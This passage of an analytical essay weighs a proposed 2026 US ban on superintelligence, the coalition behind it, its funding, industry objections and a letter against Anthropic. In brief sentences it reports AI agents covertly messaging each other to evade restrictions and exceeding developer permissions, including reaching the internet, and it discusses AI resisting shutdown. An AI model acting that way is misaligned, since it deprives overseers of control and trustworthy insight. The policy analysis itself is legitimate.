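| The bill's precursor test | Can help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions | Yes, if it can do any of these |

The leading models of 2026 already match skilled people at much programming, mathematics and written analysis, and developers can easily add new tools to them. If the bill's wording follows the summary, a prosecutor could argue that some products already on sale are superintelligence and that their makers must destroy them. The sponsors probably did not intend this, since a separate pause on advanced AI would have little purpose if the permanent ban already covered the same systems. A court might therefore read the ban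 more narrowly, but a criminal law with sentences of up to 20 years should not leave that to a court. The sponsors could specify which humans a system must match and how many tasks make a "broad range", or delete "match".

Existing systems might meet the precursor test even more easily. The sponsors themselves said that OpenAI's agents had sent one another secret messages to get around their restrictions, which is at least close to deception.

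The length of the pause would also depend heavily on the president. Setting up a department and writing its rules could take years, and a president who opposed AI could prolong the pause by working slowly. One who supported the industry could end it quickly by appointing a friendly secretary and issuing weak rules. The bill's board of experts would only advise.

Sanders and Casar did not name the Institute in their announcement or summary. The documented links are Sanders's speech at the Assembly, where he promoted the bill eight days before unveiling it, and a Senate briefing he hosted that month, with Max Tegmark among the experts. These show contact and shared aims, but not that the Institute wrote the bill. The bill also lacks an important part of the Institute's superintelligence statement, its two conditions for lifting the prohibition.

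Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. They included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself. Scholz thought an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the present course.

Its prospects in Congress are poor. Republicans controlled both chambers when the sponsors unveiled it, and NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had already rejected a moratorium because he feared losing the race to China. Many Democrats were cautious too. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that only one of nearly 20 possible presidential candidates gave a direct answer when reporters asked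 in August whether they supported Sanders's call to stop building machines that people cannot control. Senator Elizabeth Warren did support a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly.

Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which had signed the Declaration with its conditional prohibition, would not endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, had already introduced a milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. The act would lead to voluntary federal guidelines for using AI agents safely.

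When Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, it had no number, and press reports of the launch named no other sponsors. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

### Objections to sharing a platform with Bannon

Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other at the Assembly. Weingarten, Shuler, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA and Amy Kremer, the leader of Humans First, also spoke. Kremer had helped organise the Washington rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

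The harshest criticism came from the far left. In the World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), Joseph Kishore accused Sanders and the union leaders of "politically legitimizing the fascist right" when opposition to Trump was growing. He thought the alliance would confuse and weaken that opposition. He also found it absurd to denounce oligarchs at an event run by an organisation that Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin had funded.

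Kishore's point about money is fair about the past, although the Institute now refuses money from Musk's AI company. The charge of legitimising Bannon is harder to assess. He already had a large audience and did not need the Assembly to be heard, but union members who distrusted him saw their leaders share a platform with him.

Supporters of the alliance mostly answered that the issue mattered more than who their allies were. Sanders told the Assembly that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie". Alexander McCoy, who recruited on the left for Humans First before it became a conservative group, told a meeting in New York that he had made "weird bedfellows", including people he agreed with on almost nothing else. Weingarten's argument about pressure on lawmakers is a better answer because it explains what the left gains, though Kishore would presumably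 reply that Bannon gains more.

After the New York meeting, Spitfire News made the more practical objection that Democrats might provide the votes for an AI law, but the Trump administration would enforce it, and officials such as Governor Ron DeSantis would enforce the state versions. The site's example was the Kids Online Safety Act, a bipartisan bill. One of its sponsors, Senator Marsha Blackburn, has strongly suggested that she wants it to limit what children can read online about being transgender. If progressives help pass the bill, officials could use it against some of the children it was meant to protect.

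McCoy's answer doesn't address that problem, and the Sanders and Casar bill would make it worse by giving so much power to a department whose head the president would choose. Laws that let injured people sue are less vulnerable to it, because a parent or a worker can go to court without waiting for an official to act. The Declaration's principle on developer liability would allow such lawsuits, and the Institute for Family Studies wants the same right for families.

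## The case made by industry and the White House against the campaign

President Trump, his AI advisers and many of the industry's investors want the government to leave AI development largely to the developers. They argue that a slowdown would hand the lead to China, that complicated state rules burden companies, that delay would lose lives and wealth, and that nobody has shown that the predicted catastrophe is likely. Some critics also suspect that the Institute and a few rich donors paid for much of the opposition. The industry split in September 2026, when the heads of several leading companies asked for a slowdown and Trump refused.

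### The race with China

The administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, subtitled *Winning the Race*, argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's technical standards and gain most of the military and economic benefits. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese AI. In September 2026 Trump said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Two weeks later he said there would be a winner and a loser and no "second place" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*).

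This is a serious argument because a law passed in Washington does not bind a laboratory in Beijing. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre, but it is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are computing. A government could cheat on a pause, and would gain a lot by doing so if AI turns out to decide wars. Neither the superintelligence statement nor the Declaration addresses this problem.

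Anthony Aguirre's main reply is that neither side would gain from a machine nobody controls. The Future of Life Institute also appeals to public opinion, and in July 2024 its newsletter cited a poll in which 75 percent of Americans rejected the idea that US companies should race ahead without regulation to compete with China. Such a poll is useful to a campaign, but voters can be wrong about what China would do. A better reply is that the two governments could agree on limits, and the Institute has paid for a dialogue among American, Chinese and European participants on the safety of military AI.

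The argument about China works well against a long American pause with no agreement, but is much weaker against safety tests, which might delay a release by weeks or months. Trump said the United States was "leading by a lot", and a country with a large lead can delay a little and stay ahead. Cooperation is also possible, since the two governments agreed that same month to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump was unenthusiastic even about that, asking, "Why would I want to do anything?"

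In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools needed for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. According to Notebookcheck, the signatories wanted a way to slow AI research worldwide that governments could verify, in case AI systems began to build their successors. They did not call for an immediate halt. Their request gives the White House some support, because it means that nobody could reliably enforce a global pause at the time.

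### Fifty sets of rules

Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 against what he called "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". The White House counted over 1,000 AI bills in the state legislatures. A language model is the same product in Ohio as in Texas, so a developer that sells it nationally has to satisfy every state. In practice, the strictest large state may set policy for the others, whose voters had no say.

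Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, argues against heavy rules on behalf of start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech". Google can hire lawyers to compare fifty definitions of a high-risk system, but a company with five employees can't. Such rules might therefore protect large companies from competition, which is the opposite of what Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders want. The firm would rather have lawmakers punish harmful uses of AI than regulate how developers build models.

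The Institute can answer that the main state safety laws were written with start-ups in mind. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But the coalition's principles on chatbots and liability have no exemption for small companies, so a start-up that makes a companion app for teenagers would have to pay for the same kind of safety tests as Meta.

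Trump prefers to rely on existing law and the companies' own restraint. After lunch with AI executives on 29 September 2026, he praised "self-regulation" and added that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that", Rugaber and colleagues reported. Prosecutors can act against fraud or hacking that involves AI, but usually only after the damage is done, and no federal prosecutor has the job of testing a model before its release.

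The complaint about fifty state regimes is a good argument for one national standard but not for having no standard, and some of the industry has accepted this. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it wanted mandatory national safety requirements and would keep supporting some state legislation, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). The remaining dispute is whether a federal law should stop states from going further.

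### What delay would cost

Marc Andreessen, the investment firm's co-founder, made the boldest version of this argument in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. He wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His argument resembles one that economists make about drug regulation. People notice when a regulator approves a dangerous drug, because the victims can be identified, but they rarely notice the patients who die waiting when it delays a good one. An agency that is blamed only for the first mistake will tend to be too cautious, and Max Tegmark's "FDA for AI" would probably be too cautious for the same reason.

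Aguirre admits the drawback but thinks that controllable tools such as AlphaFold could deliver most of the benefits. He may be too optimistic. If the hardest diseases need a system that can plan and run its own research, a ban on combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence would prohibit the system patients most need.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent one death in ten, which is generous, and that a prohibition delayed it by a year. The delay would lead to roughly six million deaths. With about 8.2 billion people in the world, it would save more lives than were lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.07 percentage points, or one chance in 1,400. This counts only people alive now.

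Many AI researchers put the total danger far above that threshold, so they can easily justify a year's delay if it would remove enough of that danger. A pause during which nobody learned anything about control would remove none. Someone like Andreessen, who thinks the danger is close to zero, will see only the six million deaths. The argument over benefits therefore depends mostly on whether the catastrophe is plausible.

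### Doubts about extinction

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen called the fear that AI will wipe out humanity a category error. He argued that living things want to survive because evolution shaped them to compete, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build and own. He also asked what observation would prove the theory wrong, and thought that believers who could not name one had something closer to a religion than a science.

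The first part of this is weaker than it sounds. The founders' argument applies to any system that pursues an aim well enough to detect that a shutdown would prevent it from succeeding, even if the system has no instinct for survival. Developers are already training systems to pursue long tasks on their own, because customers pay for it. Andreessen's question about evidence is better, and the Institute has never answered it precisely.

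Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. An invention has to become a useful product, and then companies, hospitals and governments have to reorganise around it, which takes decades. During that time people can find faults and correct them. The paper also distinguishes intelligence from power. A clever system can do only what its access allows, so its owners can limit its permissions, monitor its actions and cut it off, as they do with unreliable employees and insecure software.

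Their political conclusion directly opposes the Institute's. They argue that restricting advanced AI to a few licensed developers would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those developers failed. They would prefer to make society more resilient through better cybersecurity and stronger institutions, because these measures help whether or not the worst predictions are right.

In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that several companies had models of similar ability and that competition among them would keep any one from taking over. Believers in a sudden takeoff had expected the best model to improve itself and leave its rivals behind. His argument would reassure people who fear a single dominant machine, but it does little to address the fear of a race in which every company cuts corners.

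Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, distrusts the newest form of the warning. He wrote that the big AI companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Scientific American quoted him after Anthropic urged developers in June 2026 to consider a pause. A warning that a product might end the world also implies that the product is very powerful. The magazine noted that sceptics could read such startling pronouncements as business strategy, and that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only days before its statement.

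Events in 2026 have weakened part of the sceptical case. AI companies reported a growing number of agents that went beyond what their developers had allowed, and OpenAI halted the release of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns. OpenAI's delay in noticing that its agents had got onto the internet especially weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They treated monitoring and limited access as the ordinary remedies, but one of the world's richest developers was slow to apply them.

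Slow adoption may also offer less protection in the area that worries the Institute most, the use of AI to do AI research. A hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy its insurers before it can rely on AI, but a laboratory that uses its own AI systems for research can adopt a new one as soon as it works.

None of this proves that a machine could kill everyone. People found the agents and stopped them, and sceptics can still reasonably say that nobody has demonstrated the many steps between evading a company's restrictions and defeating every government on earth. But their case was always stronger against a permanent ban than against independent testing, which would be worth having even if the worst outcome were a large cyberattack.

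### The executives change sides

In June 2026 a sceptic could still argue that no company would slow down. Scientific American carried a prediction that "Elon Musk would never slow down". Aguirre was more hopeful in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) on Anthropic's warning, saying that AI companies were recognising the need for a pause "both publicly and privately" and that the Institute would work with anyone who agreed.

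In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman and Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

Amodei had the most detailed plan. He wanted leading companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and Anthropic and OpenAI committed to doing so. He also wanted democratic governments to help the companies coordinate, and eventually to approach authoritarian governments, though he admitted getting China's cooperation would be hard. Altman said pacing did not mean stopping, and he expected progress to remain rapid but slower than it could have been. He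 also rejected the White House's favourite argument, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as ABC News reported.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. He and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, played down the fear of runaway AI and thought each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Both companies would lose a good deal from a slowdown, most obviously Nvidia. But Amodei and Altman also had a commercial interest, because a slowdown that applied to every company would protect the leading companies from having to outspend their rivals.

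Trump responded within a day. On a visit to Ireland, he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster (2026), *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). On 14 September he said that all the United States needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News (2026), *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found that he and his allies regarded the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving. A year earlier, Sacks had similarly accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

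The two sides met at a White House lunch two weeks later. Huang sat on Trump's right and Musk on his left. Amodei, Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also attended. Trump announced that he and the companies had signed a voluntary accord that included internal and external reviews of the technology. "They understand that they have to self-police," he said. Earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI.

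The executives' change of mind made it harder to dismiss the Institute's fears as ignorance, because the people building the systems now shared some of them. But Amodei and Altman still intend to build more powerful AI, while the Institute wants a prohibition that only scientists and the public could lift. The Institute has also distrusted voluntary accords since the companies ignored its pause letter in 2023.

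### Did the Institute buy its allies?

The Institute has been open about paying for a movement. In late 2024 or early 2025 it opened a grant programme of up to $5 million for work with unions, religious groups, parents and others. Its call for proposals, *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, says that lawmakers understand the risks but "do not feel sufficient pressure to take action". The Institute invited plans for large protests, for work inside particular political groups, and for "a movement that is impossible to ignore". It promised to favour bipartisan work and said it was unlikely to fund anything too partisan.

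The programme supported 14 projects. One was to mobilise trade unions in Germany and Greece, another to build "parent power" for AI safety, and a third to study how Buddhists might take part.

The Institute also publishes a short page on individual grants, under the recipient's name. Those most relevant to the coalition and its press coverage are:

- $1.95 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Stuart Russell leads;
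- $550,000 to the Institute for Family Studies for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI";
- $500,000 in 2023 to the Center for Humane Technology, partly for "messaging cohesion within the AI xrisk community";
- $487,000 to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, for reporting on AI companies and their relationship with governments;
- $250,000 to Encode, the youth organisation that joined the Institute's letter in October 2023;
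- $200,000 to PauseAI US, which campaigns against building powerful AI before anyone can keep it safe;
- $174,000 to the Faith Matters Foundation for Organized Intelligence, the Latter-day Saint initiative that sent two people to New Orleans.

The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* also lists a grant to HITRECORD, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's media company, for videos and other content on AI risk. Gordon-Levitt publicly defended the superintelligence statement.

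The Institute also funds some of the news coverage of the coalition. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants*, it supported Tarbell, which pays journalists to report on harm from AI and on "lobbying efforts shaping AI policy". Tarbell publishes Transformer, which discloses that the Institute is a donor. Kindora, a directory of grant-makers, lists a $2.95 million grant from the Institute to the Improve the News Foundation, a news project that Tegmark founded. The Institute says it has no editorial control over the Bureau's reporting. Even so, a news organisation can favour a donor's interests through its choice of stories.

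The published grant descriptions include no grant to the AFL-CIO, the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the Heritage Foundation, Public Citizen or Bannon's *War Room*. They cover only some of the grants, so the Institute could have paid any of these recipients. But the large unions are funded mainly by their members' dues and had their own disputes with AI companies, so they are unlikely to have adopted their position on AI to get a grant.

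The charge is more convincing for the smaller groups, though "bought" is probably the wrong word. The Institute for Family Studies was already worried about technology and children before it received the money, and the grant let it do more. The Future of Life Institute was also unlikely to fund projects that were "dismissive" of the risks from uncontrollable AI. It mostly chose people who already agreed with it and amplified their views. A legislator who hears from a family group, a Latter-day Saint initiative and a youth organisation in the same week might take them for three independent signs of public concern, although all three have received money from the same donor.

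The grants also affect how much weight to give some of the coalition's evidence. For example, the wording of the Institute for Family Studies' survey on lawsuits against AI companies deserves closer scrutiny than that of a poll by an organisation with no stake in the answer.

The Institute's giving has grown quickly. Grantable, another grant directory, lists 12 grants worth $6.3 million from the Institute's 2024 tax filing. In 2025, when the Institute began to assemble the coalition, it gave away $26.7 million.

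### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind its critics. He had co-founded the company in 2015, later left, and sued to stop it from turning its nonprofit structure into a more conventional business. In 2025, as part of that case, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to charities that had criticised it. At least seven received one, including the Institute, Encode, the San Francisco Foundation and Ekō, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

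Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had been campaigning for SB 53, made the matter public in October 2025, after a sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to him. Tyler Johnston, who founded a watchdog called the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked his organisation for all its communications with journalists and lawmakers, among other things. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduced Calvin's account, in which he called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Calvin also said he used OpenAI's products and thought some of its safety research deserved "genuine praise", but he believed the company was trying to frighten its critics into silence.

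The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports a different explanation for the subpoenas from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. He said Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He described delivery by a sheriff as standard procedure. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only submitted comments on making the bill fit with other standards.

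Kwon had some reason to ask whether Musk was still funding the Institute. Musk had been its first big donor, owned a competitor to OpenAI and was in a lawsuit with the company. But an organisation can answer that question with its donor records. Its letters to journalists and legislators would mostly reveal its political strategy, and a charity with a handful of employees has to pay lawyers even to refuse to hand them over. Several legal experts saw this as intimidation, and some current and former OpenAI employees publicly criticised the company.

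In May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to unanimously reject the claims in Musk's lawsuit, according to a news article on Encode AI's website. Musk said he would appeal (Digital Watch's *Jury rules in favour of OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jury did not have to decide whether he had any hand in the charities' campaigns, so the verdict did not vindicate Kwon's suspicion or Calvin's complaint.

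Two months later, in July 2026, Encode was one of the two nonprofits that organised the AI workers' statement, and OpenAI endorsed it as a company soon after its publication. So an organisation that the Institute had funded helped produce one of the industry's own requests for a slowdown. More than 1,200 employees chose to sign, and their employers had obvious reasons not to encourage them, which counts against any claim by critics that this was infiltration.

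### The money on each side

The industry spends its political money differently from the Institute. Companies can lobby without limit, and their owners can finance super PACs. Leading the Future, the largest pro-AI super PAC, started in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman. It wants one national set of rules for AI and supports candidates of both parties who agree. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law.

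The figures below come from the Institute's accounts, federal lobbying disclosures, the super PAC's announcement and press reports. They stop well before the November 2026 midterm elections.

| Organisation | Type of money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Institute | All spending, including grants | $46.2 million | 2025 |
| The Institute | Media and outreach | $5.8 million | 2025 |
| The Institute | Federal lobbying through an outside firm | About $450,000 | All filings to March 2026 |
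| Meta | Federal lobbying on all subjects | About $26 million | 2025 |
| OpenAI | Federal lobbying | About $3 million | 2025 |
| Anthropic | Federal lobbying | About $3 million | 2025 |
| Leading the Future | Money raised for elections | $125 million | 2025 |
| Meta's super PACs | Money committed to state elections | $65 million | By February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Gift to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards | $20 million | February 2026 |

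The rows are not strictly comparable, because Meta lobbies on privacy, taxes and competition as well as AI, and a super PAC may hold money for years before spending it. Still, Leading the Future raised more than 20 times what the Institute spent on media and outreach in the same year. As a charity, the Institute cannot respond with election spending of its own.

The Institute spent far more in 2025 than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying. Most of its money went to other organisations, and the public may not notice their connection to it. In July 2024 the Institute complained in its newsletter about Meta's advertising against AI regulation through a "dark money group", which does not have to name its donors. The complaint was fair, and it was based on reporting by Transformer, whose publisher the Institute helps to fund.

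Anthropic's gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards, means that the side favouring regulation also has the support of a rich AI company. Brockman helped to finance Leading the Future while OpenAI, the company he runs with Altman, was asking for mandatory federal safety rules.

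## Objections from people who share the concern about AI

Some of the Institute's critics agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic and want governments to act, but think the Institute is campaigning badly. They object to the wording of its main demand, its choice of allies, the number of causes it takes up, or its hostility to AI companies.

### Who decides, and what would a ban stop?

When the superintelligence statement came out in October 2025, Dean Ball and others complained that it didn't explain how to carry out a prohibition, which they thought would be difficult, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. If they are right, a legislator who agrees with the statement still doesn't know what to put in a bill.

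Someone would have to declare that a "broad scientific consensus" existed. Congress could give the job to the National Academies, which already advise it on science, or to a new panel, but whoever chose the panel's members would largely determine its answer. The threshold would matter just as much. If nine in ten researchers had to agree that superintelligence was safe, a small minority could keep the prohibition in place forever, whereas a simple majority could end it while 49 percent of the experts still expected a disaster. AI companies also employ many of the people who understand these systems best, so Congress would have to either exclude many of those experts or give the companies' staff a vote.

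The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence but doesn't say how an inspector could tell that a project was heading toward it. The Institute defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No product on sale in late 2026 does that, so the ban might not stop anything at first, even though development starts long before a system is finished. Anthony Aguirre's proposed limits on computing power would give inspectors something to check, but they would also catch some harmless large models and miss dangerous ones that needed less computing power.

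Since September 2026, the Institute has more specifically targeted recursive self-improvement, but a regulator would still have to decide what counts. The Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's share prospectus, its model Claude writes over 90 percent of its own code. The Declaration forbids only systems that improve themselves autonomously. If an engineer approves thousands of lines of Claude's code without reading them closely, one inspector might call that human direction and another might not. The strictness of the rule would determine whether it halts much of the industry's research immediately or hardly affects it.

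The blogger Scott Alexander and others defended the statement, saying that a public consensus motivates people to work out specific policies. A 1992 climate treaty offers some precedent. Governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate without defining the word, and they have argued over the numbers ever since. The treaty did start the negotiations, as Alexander would expect, but emissions kept rising during them.

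Ball and Alexander disagree about whether people who support the general demand would still support it once the details were specified. The evidence so far slightly favours Ball. When Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar wrote a definition, a regulator and prison terms into a bill, the Alliance for Secure AI would not endorse it, although it had signed the Declaration. It is too early to tell which of the Institute's allies will support the Institute's own draft bill.

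### Allies who put off moderates

People often judge a proposal by who supports it. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen told students which party supported a welfare policy, and they tended to adopt their own party's position regardless of what the policy contained. A voter who dislikes both Sanders and Steve Bannon might therefore turn against an AI law after learning that both want it. Even people who fear extinction can react this way, as Phil Hazelden did at the joint protest in Britain.

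The Institute answers by presenting Bannon and Sanders together. Support from only one of them would mark the cause as belonging to the right or the left, but neither party can easily dismiss a demand that both men make. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, made a similar argument about the superintelligence statement. It called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, and thought their breadth answered critics who had dismissed the danger for lack of mainstream support.

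This reply works for committed Republicans and Democrats, who each get a signal from their own side, but less well for moderates, who may distrust both. The Institute and its critics disagree about which legislators need persuading. The Institute thinks politicians act when their own supporters demand it, while its critics think cautious moderates hold the deciding votes. Both could be right at different stages, since pressure from loyal supporters can get a bill introduced and moderates can then defeat it. An experiment that showed voters the same bill with and without the two men's names would settle part of the disagreement.

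Advocates can also try to win over the other party by changing the bill instead of recruiting new supporters. The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington organisation run by Jason Green-Lowe, urged Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. In April 2025 it rewrote its model bill to suit Republicans, so that the bill relied more on private auditors and less on a government bureaucracy. Conservatives could support that version for conservative reasons, whatever they thought of Bannon.

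### Too many causes

One argument for a narrower campaign is that Congress passes few laws. A senator who has voted for a bill on children's chatbots can tell voters that he has dealt with AI, and may feel less pressure to act on systems that could escape human control. On this view, the Institute's allies compete with its original cause for lawmakers' limited attention, and the allies' demands are easier to meet.

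The Institute could reply that the risk of extinction was getting little public attention anyway, so other issues could not take much away from it. Its staff believe that people who become concerned about AI because of their children or jobs will later worry about losing control of it too. Green-Lowe's experience gives this some support. His organisation held panels for congressional staff on subjects such as AI and music or AI and education, mainly to meet people who didn't know the organisation. He found that looking closely at any aspect of AI usually revealed "some of its more threatening risks".

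His bill, however, covered only the most advanced general-purpose systems and the chips they need, because he thought most AI models did little to increase the dangers he cared about. He would talk to staff about almost anything but asked Congress for one kind of law. The Declaration, by contrast, combines 33 principles, which makes it easier for a legislator to pick the convenient ones.

Some critics would rather the Institute focused on the harm AI already does. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, thinks Anthropic has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from existing technology, such as ordinary chatbot errors. The same objection would apply to a campaign about extinction alone.

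The underlying dispute is whether concern about one harm spreads to others or takes attention away from them. An open letter against Anthropic in November 2026 is a partial test, because its first sentence is about self-improving AI. The signatories included Sarah Gardner, co-founder of the child safety group Heat Initiative; Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild; and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Their signatures suggest that concern can spread, but the letter's first sentence also warns about concentrated power, which may have been their main reason for signing. The names on the letter's website did not include the leaders of the AFL-CIO, the American Federation of Teachers or SAG-AFTRA.

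### The MisAnthropic Statement

The argument for working with AI companies is that they control the systems, and a careful company can do some good that outsiders can't. Anthropic has long made this argument about itself. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the company's theory that a leading developer gains influence in Washington and can use it to push for adequate laws. When Nathan Calvin of Encode asked in October 2026 why anyone should trust Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that it was pursuing a "race to the top", meaning that a responsible developer at the frontier raises the standard for everyone else (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026).

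If that theory is right, the letter against Anthropic was a mistake. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety organised the letter and published it on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". They say it has used its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees even as it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and has lobbied for "self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

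The charge about self-improvement has the most support, some of it from Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute says that the company's prospectus warns it may "imminently" reach the point where AI dramatically accelerates its progress, and that the independent evaluator METR found evidence that AI had already nearly doubled the speed of Anthropic's development work. Whether this is reckless depends on how well Anthropic can control the process, which these figures don't measure.

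Anthropic did weaken its pledges in February 2026, when it dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its systems became too dangerous. But it is unfair to say the company did this "quietly", since CNN reported the change that month.

The charge about lobbying rests partly on a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices and Politico published in October. Hashim, who writes for Transformer, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The Institute supports Transformer's publisher. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He also thought passing it might be no better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

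Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, explained that officials had wanted to see the company's published proposals as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company would like to become law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz objected that when an organisation circulates a bill, it tells Congress what it is asking for. He has a good point, because negotiators usually start from the text in front of them and seldom make it stricter at the request of people who never saw it.

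About 430 people had signed the letter by the evening of 19 November, according to Frank's *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (2026). They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Tegmark, Aguirre and Jason Van Beek of the Institute also signed, as did Joe Allen, Bannon's former technology editor, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, admitted that the signatories "disagree on almost everything". The letter proposes no law, which explains how Verdon could sign beside people who want a ban. Some other signatories had a commercial interest, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Elon Musk's xAI and now runs another AI company.

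Hendrycks also said that some groups privately agreed with the letter but were afraid to sign it. If they feared losing access or money, their good relations with Anthropic had kept them from criticising it freely. Their caution also suggests that they thought those relations were worth keeping, and the Institute's critics would agree.

Anthropic's public defence was general. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said the company had tried to show "it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", and that it remained true to its vision. Two months earlier, after a researcher resigned in protest, the company had said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). Neither reply addresses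 the complaint that a company can test its models carefully and still be building something nobody can control.

Anthropic was a strange choice of target, because it had recently conceded more than its rivals when Amodei called for a slowdown in September. The signatories condemned his company by name but did not name Meta, which had opposed a slowdown. Other executives could conclude that it is safer to admit nothing. The letter's defenders would answer that Anthropic's reputation makes it dangerous, because legislators who would distrust a safety bill from Meta might accept one from Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

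Aguirre left room for cooperation. He wanted Anthropic to stop pursuing AI self-improvement immediately and to push for a binding law that would make its competitors stop too. He and Amodei both say they want rules for the whole industry, but they disagree about whether a company that gained influence by leading the race will use that influence to support rules that would end its lead.

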